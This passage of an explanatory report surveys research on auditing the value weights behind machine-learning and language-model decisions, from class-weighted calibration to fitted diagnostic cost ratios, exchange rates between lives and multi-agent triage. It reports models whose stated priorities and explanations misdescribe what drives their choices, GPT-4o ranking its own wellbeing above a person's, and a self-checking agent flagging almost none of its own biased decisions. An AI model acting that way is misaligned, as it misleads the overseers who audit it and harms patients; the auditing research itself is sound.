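**score = bq / (bq + 1 − q)**

A weight of 99 turns a true risk of 1% into a score of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99), or 50%.

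| True risk | Score when b = 99 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

Someone who knows b can recover the true risk by solving for q:

**q = score / (score + b × (1 − score))**

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this correction on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images and trained versions with weights equivalent to b = 1, 9 and 99, averaging several models at each weight to reduce random variation. Only the version with equal weights gave calibrated scores. The other two versions' scores differed from the observed pneumonia rates by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts, and the correction restored their calibration.

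The correction assumes what Caplin and colleagues call loss-calibration, which means that moving all the patients with one score to another score would not reduce the model's total penalty. A model that is overconfident for some other reason, such as memorising its training images, would fail this condition, and its corrected scores would still be wrong.

They knew b because they had set it. An auditor who doesn't know it can estimate it from follow-up data by rearranging the formula in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

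**b = odds implied by the score / observed odds of disease**

If 1% of the patients who score 50% turn out to be sick, b is 1 / (0.01 / 0.99) = 99. Repeating the calculation at other scores should also give 99. If it doesn't, something other than a simple weight is distorting the scores.

A constant b doesn't prove that anyone made a value judgement. The same pattern appears if the disease was more common in the training data than it is among the hospital's patients. Developers also give positive cases extra weight only because a disease is rare, so that the model doesn't learn to call everyone healthy. For this reason, the pneumonia detector that Caplin and colleagues started from gave positive cases a relative weight of about 0.99, equivalent to b = 99.

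The value weight depends on both b and the cut-off the hospital applies to the score. If the hospital acts at a score s, its cost ratio is b × (1 − s) / s. With b = 99, a cut-off of 50% implies that a missed case is as bad as 99 false alarms, and a cut-off of 90% lowers that to 11. A developer who added the weight only because pneumonia is rare, and left the cut-off at 50%, would have set a cost ratio of 99 without meaning to.

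### Do weights in training achieve their purpose?

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training models for a developer who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One put the 99-to-1 weight into training. The other trained with ordinary penalties and converted the scores afterwards with a version of the formula above. The second method did better on the weighted penalty, even though the first was supposed to minimise it.

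The tests covered four conditions visible on chest X-rays and two standard collections of small photographs. In each test, one category carried the extra weight. The table gives the average penalty over five training runs, and lower is better.

| Category with the extra weight | Weights in training | Weights added afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
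| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (an abnormal shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Photographs of cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Photographs of maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

For pneumonia, adding the weights afterwards did better in every run and at every stage of training. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller, because a better probability changes a diagnosis only if it crosses a cut-off. The gain was about 6% for pneumonia, 2% for a collapsed lung and nothing for the other two conditions, on a measure that gives credit for correct diagnoses and extra credit for the weighted condition.

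Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between learning how likely each patient is to be ill and choosing what score to report. The weight gives a model the right incentive for choosing a score but can weaken its incentive to learn the risks. With b = 99, the best score is 92% for a patient with a 10% risk and 99% for one with a 50% risk. Failing to tell these patients apart adds only a small penalty, so training does little to teach the model the difference.

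At very low risks the incentive is reversed, and Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might work better where the early learning is easy. Earlier research had found little difference between the methods, but it studied models with only two possible answers, whereas these models chose among several. The results also don't support leaving the weights out, because models trained with the weight did much better by the weighted standard than ordinary models with unconverted scores.

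### Separating values from prediction

Gans extends the argument to users with different values. Under his conditions, a model trained without a cost ratio is at least as useful as a weighted one to anyone who maximises expected outcomes, whatever costs they assign to errors. The proof covers only predictions with two possible outcomes. It also assumes that the models each method might produce can all be ranked from least to most informative, which he calls a substantive restriction. His result isn't guaranteed for a penalty as large as 99, so the case for separation at that weight depends on experiments like those of Autor and colleagues.

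Welfare weights can stay out of the prediction too. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues consider a planner who gives extra weight to a disadvantaged group when admitting people to a programme. They prove that the planner should build the same predictive model as someone with no such preference, using all the available data, and apply the extra weight only when deciding whom to admit. This holds even if the data are biased, as long as they contain some useful information.

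Separating the probability estimates from the decision threshold makes an audit easier because the auditor can check each against different evidence. Outcome records show whether the probabilities are right, and the threshold gives the weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm. If the hospital's managers or a regulator disagree with that weight, they can change it without retraining the model.

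Rambachan and colleagues go further and propose that companies disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. A regulator with all three would know which characteristics predict the outcome, so a company could no longer screen people out using an irrelevant characteristic and claim that it was predictive. In their model of a market where some companies discriminate, this disclosure eliminates discrimination. The model assumes that people with the same observed characteristics have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what the software should predict, and Rambachan and colleagues cite the hospital care programme as a case where people disagreed about this.

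### Fitting costs to a language model's diagnoses

Developers train a language model partly on people's ratings of its answers, which Gans describes as another way of building preferences into the model. Its diagnoses therefore mix beliefs with values.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two using only black-box access. They give the model a description of a patient and ask for the probability of the disease. In a separate query, they give it the same description and ask whether it can make a decision and what it would decide if forced. If the model says it can't make a decision, they count that as deferring.

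The researchers then fit c_FP and c_FN, the costs from the threshold rule, and c_defer, the cost of deferring. If the model's stated probability of disease is p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing the disease, p × c_FN for ruling it out, and c_defer for deferring.

As in the PROGRESA audit, a random utility model allows for inconsistent choices. The probability of each action is

**exp(−expected cost of the action) / sum of exp(−expected cost) over all three actions**

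and a computer searches for the costs that make the observed decisions most likely. Again, only the ratios between the costs have a meaning.

Suppose the costs are 4 for a false positive, 12 for a false negative and 2 for deferring. For a patient with a stated 30% probability of disease, diagnosing has an expected cost of 2.8, ruling out 3.6 and deferring 2. The formula gives these choices probabilities of 27%, 12% and 61%. Without noise, the model would rule out the disease below a probability of 2/12, or 17%, diagnose it above 1 − 2/4, or 50%, and defer in between. From those two thresholds, an auditor could work out that a false negative costs three times as much as a false positive, and that deferring costs half as much as a false positive.

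The study covered four problems. Two used public patient data, on structural heart disease and on diabetes or prediabetes. The other two, on fever and colic in children, used statistical models whose structure clinicians had specified. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given the probability it stated and the costs from the source named at the top of each column.

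| Model | Costs the model recommends | Costs fitted to its ordinary decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, with target costs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |

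The fitted costs therefore explain between 61% and 82% of ordinary decisions. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy a little, because the researchers fitted the costs to the same decisions they used to test them. Some models deferred almost every time, and they also score well because a cost of deferring close to zero fits all their decisions. That leaves very few decisions from which to estimate the ratio between the costs of missed cases and false alarms, which is another form of Laidlaw and Russell's problem of clear cases.

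Frequent deferral is also less informative than it seems. The ordinary prompt doesn't mention that deferring has a downside, and one of the questions, whether a child's temperature meets the definition of a fever, could be settled with a thermometer.

### What the models say their costs are

A much simpler audit is to ask the model for its cost ratio. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did so, both for each disease in general and for individual patients. All four models tended to give a higher ratio of missed-case cost to false-alarm cost than the one fitted to their decisions. The costs that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning recommended for diabetes matched none of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%. Asking about a specific patient slightly improved the match for two models, worsened it for one and barely changed it for the fourth.

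The researchers interpret this as a failure to describe the costs that govern the models' decisions. But the prompt asks what the relative costs *should* be, not what costs the model uses. A doctor might sincerely say that missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as a needless test and still act as if the ratio were 10. The gap is therefore good evidence that a model's stated priorities don't predict its decisions, and weaker evidence that it can't report how it decides. The first point matters more to an auditor, because a hospital that relied on a chatbot's stated priorities would be badly misinformed.

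### Can a prompt set the cost ratio?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues also put target costs in the prompt and fitted the costs again. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the target, but some stopped short, some went past it and some moved away from it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most accurate, but its ratios still moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% at minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's ratios were the most likely to move away from the target.

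The fitted costs were still useful for predicting how much a prompt would help. The researchers estimated the total cost of each model's errors, measured by the target costs, if the model adopted those costs exactly. The predicted improvement correlated at 0.56 with the actual one. When they replaced the target with the costs the model had adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. The first predictions were therefore off mostly because models adopted the wrong costs, not because their behaviour didn't fit any set of costs.

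Newer models follow such instructions better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied the method to emergency triage, deciding whether to send a patient to an emergency department. They instructed models to use cost ratios from 0.1 to 100. GPT-5.4 came close to the requested ratio across most of that range, as did DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the requested ratio when reasoning was off.

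A model's decision threshold can move in the right direction when the cost ratio changes without moving in proportion to it. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) gave models explicit cost ratios for diabetes risk, but cautions that its tests don't establish proportionality. A hospital that writes "missing a case is ten times as bad" into a prompt therefore needs to check that the model weights a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm, rather than only twice as heavily.

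Yamin, Kelly and colleagues also use the method to reinterpret a reported failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended emergency care for only 48% of the patients who clearly needed it, while sending about 10% of the others unnecessarily. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues conclude that much of this failure came from an implicit preference against referring people, rather than from an inability to recognise emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked patients by urgency very well, as did the other models tested. They gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%.

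That explanation is only partly convincing, because the improvement came without any increase in needless referrals. A model that lowers its threshold catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. If false alarms don't rise, the original decisions must have made poor use of the model's own probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. They also couldn't test the service itself, since that version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions. Their more general finding, which doesn't depend on this case, is that when no priority was stated, the cost ratio varied substantially between models and even between reasoning settings of one model. A hospital that upgrades its software may therefore change its value weights without knowing it.

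### Is the stated probability what the model acts on?

All these cost ratios depend on the probability the model outputs. If the model diagnoses a disease whenever that probability is at least 20%, and it can't defer, the implied ratio is 4. If its decisions actually follow an estimate half as high (10%), the true ratio is 9.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested whether random errors would affect the cost ratio. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five answers to the same question changed it by less than 2%. Neither check can detect a model that always overstates or understates the probability it acts on.

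The stated probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs. Asking the same question again typically changed Llama's answer by about 10 percentage points, but adding costs to the question changed it by 22. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 9 and 16. The chance that a patient has diabetes doesn't depend on how bad it would be to miss it, so some of the value judgement had affected the stated probability. The researchers therefore used probabilities from prompts without costs in their main analysis.

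*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops stricter tests. Suppose a model gives the same probability to a group of patients, but its decisions still tend to separate the sick from the healthy. Those decisions must draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. The models failed in this way. An auditor who fits costs to such decisions may mistake the effect of that extra information for values or noise.

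In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), by contrast, models estimated their chance of succeeding at a task and decided whether to accept a contract for it. Their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes from the philosophy of mind the view that a system has a belief if attributing that belief predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, whether a model believes the probabilities it states can vary by task, so the auditor has to test this for each one.

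When the researchers in the diagnosis study put each model's own probability into the decision prompt, GPT-5 with high reasoning went from 74.6% consistency to 100%. If the model had already been acting on that probability, repeating it should have made little difference. All the models also became more decisive, as if they now assigned a larger penalty to deferring. The researchers conclude that stating a probability changes a model's effective preferences as well as its information.

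Some of the extra decisiveness may simply be imitation, since models often copy examples. Each prompt in the paper's appendix ends with a sample answer to show the format. In the ordinary prompt, the sample answer is that the model cannot decide, while in the prompts that supply a probability or a set of costs, it is that the model can. Running the ordinary prompt with each sample answer in turn would show how much the sample matters.

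### Labels, order and extra options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured how much such details of presentation affect choices. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. A language model gives every possible next word or letter a numerical score and picks one at random, with higher-scoring options more likely. Buchanan and Foster show that this procedure is mathematically identical to a random utility model, in which the scores represent value and a setting called temperature controls the amount of noise. For models whose scores are public, an auditor can therefore read the strength of a preference from the scores instead of estimating it from repeated choices.

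The models passed the basic tests of rational choice. They always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences were almost never circular. But when the two options were identical, nine of the twelve models gave one label at least 95% of the probability on average, whereas an unbiased model would have given each 50%. Most of the models whose scores were public favoured the first option.

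Buchanan and Foster consider this order effect harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way. It is more serious for an audit of cost ratios. A diagnostic threshold is the point at which two actions are equally good, and the cases near it provide nearly all the information about the ratio. If a model tends to pick whichever answer comes first when the options are evenly matched, the estimated threshold will shift. Auditors can correct for this by presenting every case twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaging the results, as Buchanan and Foster did for their main estimates.

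Adding an option causes a problem that reversing the order of the options doesn't fix. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on risk and return. In a standard random utility model, an extra option takes some probability from the first two but leaves the odds between them unchanged. In their tests, the odds typically shifted by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model, between 5 and 6 for GPT-4o, and about 15 for Gemma 4.

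The diagnosis study relies on the same assumption, because deferring is a third option alongside diagnosing a disease and ruling it out. The assumption may hold better for its models, since most of them reason before answering, whereas Buchanan and Foster tested models that answered financial questions immediately. Deferring is also often sensible, unlike choosing a portfolio that is worse in every way. An auditor can test the assumption by presenting the same patients with and without the option to defer. If the estimated weight of a missed case relative to a false alarm changes, it depends on the design of the questionnaire as much as on the model.

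## Language models choosing between lives: estimating exchange rates

Giving a language model the option to defer can change the cost ratio that an auditor infers from its diagnoses. The permitted answers matter even more in a related audit, where the model chooses whom to save. From these choices, the auditor calculates how many lives of one kind the model treats as equal to one life of another. Researchers call this number an exchange rate, and it looks like a welfare weight on lives.

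The best-known exchange rates come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Later experiments give stronger evidence for the direction of such preferences than for their size. They also show that the preferences can disappear when the model has another way to answer.

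### From single letters to a ratio

The audit needs only black-box access. Each prompt describes two outcomes, such as saving ten people in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and asks which state of the world the model would prefer. The model must reply with just "A" or "B" (a forced choice), so it can't answer that the outcomes are equally good. The researchers ask each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and record how often each outcome wins.

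They then fit a random utility model to these frequencies, as in the PROGRESA audit, but with noise that follows a bell curve. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a noise variance σ_x², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

**P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))**

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%.

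For the questions about lives, each outcome is a number N of people of one kind. The researchers fit a curve for each kind:

**U(N) = a × ln(N) + b**

The constant b is the utility of saving one person, and a measures how much the number of people matters. Doubling the number adds 0.69 × a. Two groups are equally good when their curves reach the same height. If a is the same for groups X and Y, the number of lives in X that equal one life in Y is

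**exp((b_Y − b_X) / a)**

With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.5 in b gives exp(3), or about 20 lives to one.

| Difference in b | Exchange rate if a = 0.5 | Exchange rate if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 2.0 | 55 | 7.4 |

A modest gap therefore becomes a large ratio when a is small, meaning that the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. A rate of 20 to 1 could come from a strong preference between two nationalities, or from a weaker one in a model whose choices hardly depend on whether 5 people or 50 are saved.

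If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. Suppose the slope a is 0.5 and the intercept b is 0 for one country, while a is 0.6 and b is 1 for another. One life in the second country is then valued the same as about 7 in the first, but 100 lives are valued the same as about 1,860, a rate of nearly 19. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one figure.

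The rate also differs from a welfare weight, which applies to each unit of benefit. On these curves, adding one person to a group of N raises the group's utility by roughly a / N, so if the slopes are equal, an eleventh American adds as much as an eleventh Japanese person. The difference in b gives one country's group a fixed amount of extra utility, whatever its size.

### What GPT-4o's choices implied

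Mazeika and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in 11 countries. Nigeria, Pakistan and India ranked highest, China and Japan were in the middle, and Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States ranked lowest. In a separate comparison of religions, the model's choices implied a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. Its choices also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some named people. Mazeika and colleagues call these "deeply ingrained biases" and note that the model may deny preferring one nationality if asked directly.

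The order of the countries runs roughly from poorer to richer, which suggests an explanation unrelated to the value of a life. The prompt presents the two options as observations about the world, so a model might assume that an American patient would probably have received treatment anyway and that news of a rescue in Nigeria represents a larger gain. The choice would then reflect a belief about the treatment effect. With only a one-line description of people saved, and no trial like PROGRESA's, an auditor can't separate that belief from a welfare weight.

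A later version of *Utility Engineering*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, acknowledges a related problem. The prompts don't describe the rest of the world, so each model can supply its own assumptions. If those assumptions include an existing cure for cancer, for example, the model may assign little utility to the observation that cancer has been cured. The researchers say they found little distortion from this in practice, but they recommend studying it.

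### A neutral answer makes the ranking disappear

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that forcing the model to choose was producing the unequal values. They gave GPT-4o every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders, and asked it to rate its preference on two scales: a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and a four-point scale with no middle option, so that the model had to lean towards one country.

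On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, and each country scored exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four-point scale, the scores became unequal again. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask for them.

This has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o may be indifferent between nationalities and break ties consistently when it has to choose. Or it may have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable reply to a question about nationality, while still favouring some countries when that reply isn't available. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The first would reassure a hospital that uses a model only for advice, but the second would worry a hospital whose software requires the model to name a patient.

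Khan and colleagues also point out that they averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates. A model that favors Japanese people only to break ties would save two Americans over one Japanese person, whereas a model that values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would save the Japanese person.

Fitted curves can make a tie-breaking preference look like a willingness to trade lives. Suppose a model always saves the larger group and favours Japan only when the numbers are equal. An auditor tests groups of 1, 10 and 100, and the model ranks the outcomes, from worst to best, as 1 American, 1 Japanese person, 10 Americans, 10 Japanese people, and so on. If the fitted utilities are evenly spaced, a tenfold increase in numbers is worth two steps and nationality is worth one. The exchange rate is then √10, or about 3.2, Americans per Japanese person, although the model would always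 save two Americans over one Japanese person. An auditor can guard against this by including close comparisons, such as one life against two, and publishing the raw choices alongside the rates.

### The case for forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models can express indifference in a forced choice by giving the same letter whatever the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts "always A" as a 50% preference for each option, and this made the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models. If GPT-4o were indifferent to nationality in the same way, the method should have found equal utilities.

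This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that the ranking comes from the order of the options. But the example also shows that indifference can cover a wide range. GPT-4o's choices fit any price for the car between $1,000 and $10,000, while the fitted curves would produce a single price. A rate of ten to one between countries could likewise be a single estimate from an equally wide range.

The later version of the paper also compares GPT-4o with a program that answers at random. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, but only 50.3% of the random program's, so GPT-4o's choices were far from arbitrary. However, this test used 500 very different outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. A model can rank those consistently without having precise preferences between people in France and people in Germany.

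The robustness checks have a similar limitation. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabelled the options and placed the questions within long software-engineering texts. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities remained highly correlated. But exchange rates depend exponentially on utility gaps, so even small differences in utility can change them substantially. If two sets of utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, a typical outcome's utility differs by about 0.3 between them. With a = 0.5, a change of 0.3 in the gap between two countries multiplies or divides their exchange rate by 1.8.

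None of these five checks lets the model give a neutral answer, so the later version doesn't resolve the dispute with Khan and colleagues. It moves the exchange rates from the main text to an appendix but leaves the figures for GPT-4o unchanged. It also concedes that some moral rules are awkward to express as utilities. A rule against ranking people by nationality seems to be one of them, because a model that follows it has no correct answer when "A" and "B" are the only choices.

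### Neutral answers in 24 models

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the effect of neutral options more widely, though on abstract values such as truthfulness, privacy and justice instead of lives. They asked 24 models to compare 16 such values in pairs, which gave one ranking. They inferred a second ranking from the actions the models chose in 3,000 written dilemmas where the values conflict. They call the first ranking "stated" and the second "revealed", although choosing an action in a written dilemma is still answering a question.

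When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. Under the forced format, all of these comparisons had counted as preferences.

The researchers then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement varied widely between models when both sets of questions forced a choice. It rose markedly when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Evidently, a ranking predicts a model's forced choices better when it leaves out comparisons on which the model shows no firm preference.

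When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The researchers rank values using only the decisive answers, and some models gave hardly any, which left little data to correlate. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the stated values stopped mattering.

The result suggests that an audit of exchange rates should ask each question twice, first with a neutral option and then without. The pairs on which a model chooses a side even when it could stay neutral are the best candidates for real preferences. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities fails this test, since Khan and colleagues found no pair on which it chose a side when it could stay neutral.

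Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This seldom brought the choices closer to the ranking, and it moved them further from it for all the Claude models they tested. A developer who writes "treat all lives equally" into a prompt can't assume the model will do so.

### Pushing the choice in both directions

A model that divides its choices evenly between two groups may still favour one of them when a prompt is worded to influence it. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* by adding a short cue to the prompt and then reversing it. For example, the user personally prefers to save the poor group in one version and the rich group in the other.

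The triage questions compared groups that differed by sex, age, wealth, handedness or nationality (American or Nigerian). Each group had 1 to 10 people, and the researchers tested every combination of sizes, including the close comparisons needed to estimate an exchange rate. They used seven kinds of cue and tested five model families with and without reasoning.

They measured how far a cue moves a model in its intended direction by the change in log odds:

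**steerability towards a group = ln(odds of choosing it with the cue) − ln(odds of choosing it without)**

Say a model saves the poor group half the time when there is no cue. A cue in favour of the poor raises this to 80%, which is a steerability of ln(4), or 1.39. A cue in favour of the rich makes the model save the rich group 60% of the time, a steerability of ln(1.5), or 0.41. The model would look impartial in an audit without cues, yet a user can move it towards the poor much more easily than towards the rich.

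Adding a cue to the triage questions changed the choice rate by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the questions changed it by 1.1. Among the triage conditions that looked neutral without a cue, 44.4% showed a statistically significant asymmetry between cues in the two directions. Measuring only the baseline preference therefore leaves out much of what an auditor would want to know about a system that reads messages from users.

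Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. These reversals made up 17.7% of the significant effects in triage overall, but 75% of those for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. For example, when DeepSeek with reasoning had to choose between 5 young people and 6 old people, it normally saved the old, but a cue in their favour led it to save the young in 6 of 8 trials. In such cases, the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, as if the models were correcting for an improper request.

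When the researchers later asked the models about a sample of these reversals, 78% of the responses identified the cue but described it as having no effect on the choice. Models' explanations, like the cost ratios they recommend for diagnosis, are a poor substitute for testing their choices.

In triage, reasoning weakened the influence of social pressure, such as the user's preference or an emotional appeal, by an average of 65%. But it more than tripled the influence of worked examples in which the smaller group was saved, apparently because the models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. Letting a model reason therefore does not guarantee equal treatment if its prompt includes biased past decisions.

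Blandfort and colleagues don't claim to measure what a model values. An asymmetry might be desirable, for instance if a model resists pushes towards discrimination but accepts pushes away from it.

### Medical allocation with one detail added

Exchange-rate questions give the model only group membership and numbers. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) also supplied clinical facts. They told four models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to recommend on clinical grounds which of two patients should have priority for treatment. Both patients would gain about 20 years of healthy life if treatment worked. The chance of success was 85% for Person A and slightly lower for Person B.

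After the model answered, the researchers repeated the question with an added sentence, such as one saying that Person B was a primary caregiver and Person A was not. Details about caregiving, low income and parenthood moved the recommendation towards Person B in all four models. Age moved it towards the younger patient, and sex had no meaningful effect. Repeating the question unchanged, or adding an irrelevant fact about case numbers, produced no significant shift.

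The scarce-goods rule converts these changes into welfare weights. Person A's expected gain is 85% of 20 years, or 17. When Person B's chance of success is 82.5%, their expected gain is 16.5, so a model that switches to Person B must give them a weight of at least 17 / 16.5, or 1.03. When the chance is 78.75%, the minimum is 1.08, and GPT-5-mini still switched noticeably often for caregivers and patients on low incomes. But in further tests with a gap of 5 years, recommendations no longer switched. Person B gains 12 years at that gap, so a weight above 17 / 12, or 1.42, would have put them first.

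These recommendations therefore imply weights much closer to one than GPT-4o's ten to one. The comparison is imperfect because the models are newer, the details did not include nationality, and the instructions stressed clinical factors. Part of the weight may also reflect expected benefits to others, such as the people who depend on a caregiver. Even so, the models in both studies favoured people from poorer backgrounds or poorer countries. An auditor should expect a model to favour these groups in close cases, but has little reason to expect it to sacrifice large clinical benefits for them.

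The size of the shift also depended on whether the model could see its own first answer, a design choice many developers would consider trivial. The difference was significant in half of the 32 combinations of model and detail. Three of the models usually moved further towards Person B when they could see their first answer, while DeepSeek V4 Flash usually moved less. Gibson and colleagues suggest that when a question is repeated with a new fact, a model treats the repetition as a hint that the fact should matter. Hospital software that updates a patient's record and queries the model again could give the same hint by accident.

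Wording also mattered. GPT-5.2 switched twice as often when the prompt described Person B as disadvantaged and Person A as privileged instead of just stating their incomes. It was still instructed to focus on clinical considerations.

### Leaving the choice to chance

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models to give a kidney to one of two patients or draw lots between them. Unlike an answer of "no preference", drawing lots is a decision. Patient A had no history of harmful behaviour. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to their illness. The researchers adapted the cases from an earlier study of human participants and tested 12 models, 7 of them both with and without reasoning.

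The models blamed Patient B for the behaviour about as much as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people. Most people gave the kidney to Patient A, but the models usually chose to allocate it at random and agreed that deciding by behaviour would be unfair. If anything, reasoning made them favour random allocation more.

This answer is better evidence of equal weights than a neutral survey response, because a hospital could carry it out. It also concerns a characteristic that many people think should count, so the models were not just repeating popular opinion.

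A hospital would still have to build the lottery. If its software accepts only a patient's name, the model is again forced to choose between patients. Ordinary code should draw the lot, because the bias towards particular labels that Buchanan and Foster found could skew a random pick by the model.

### Triage by a team of agents

A developer may divide a triage decision among several AI agents and have one check another's work. *KillBench*, a benchmark from White Circle, tested single models in forced life-or-death choices. According to *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026), it found bias by nationality, religion and body type that varied substantially between models. Arslan extended the benchmark's design to a simulated disaster in which patients compete for hospital beds.

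The simulation used pairs of invented patients with identical medical descriptions and one difference, such as religion or brand of phone. The same technique exposed the effect of age in the UK liver score. In one version, a single copy of GPT-4o-mini assessed the patients, allocated the beds and checked its own decisions. In the other, nine copies shared the work, with two acting as auditors.

The two patients in a pair had different outcomes in 6.9% of cases with one agent and 6.1% with nine, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Arslan attributes all of these mismatches to the characteristic that varied. That claim is too strong, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a bed may be free for one patient and not for the other. Pairs of identical patients would have shown how often outcomes differ for these reasons. The figures also don't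 show which groups did better, so they can't be converted into exchange rates.

The study is more informative about checking decisions. An agent reviewing its own decisions flagged fewer than 1% of them under each of the five policies it was supposed to enforce, while separate auditors flagged 7% to 62%, depending on the policy. But in the nine-agent version, 30% of the unequal outcomes went completely undetected. The share was 43.8% when the auditors could review only one case per time step and 18.4% when they had enough capacity.

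The overloaded auditors missed more because they reviewed fewer cases. They looked at 65.6% of the unequal outcomes instead of all of them, but caught about the same share of those they reviewed. Arslan then changed the order of the queue so that auditors first saw refusals and decisions whose explanations mentioned a protected characteristic. With no extra capacity, they reviewed 91.7% of the unequal outcomes. The share they caught also rose, from 56.2% to 79.2%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

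## Hiring tools: matched applications and New York City's audit law

The triage simulation compared patients who differed in one detail. Researchers first used this method to study human employers. In a matched-application test, they send employers applications that differ in one attribute, usually a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex, and compare the responses.

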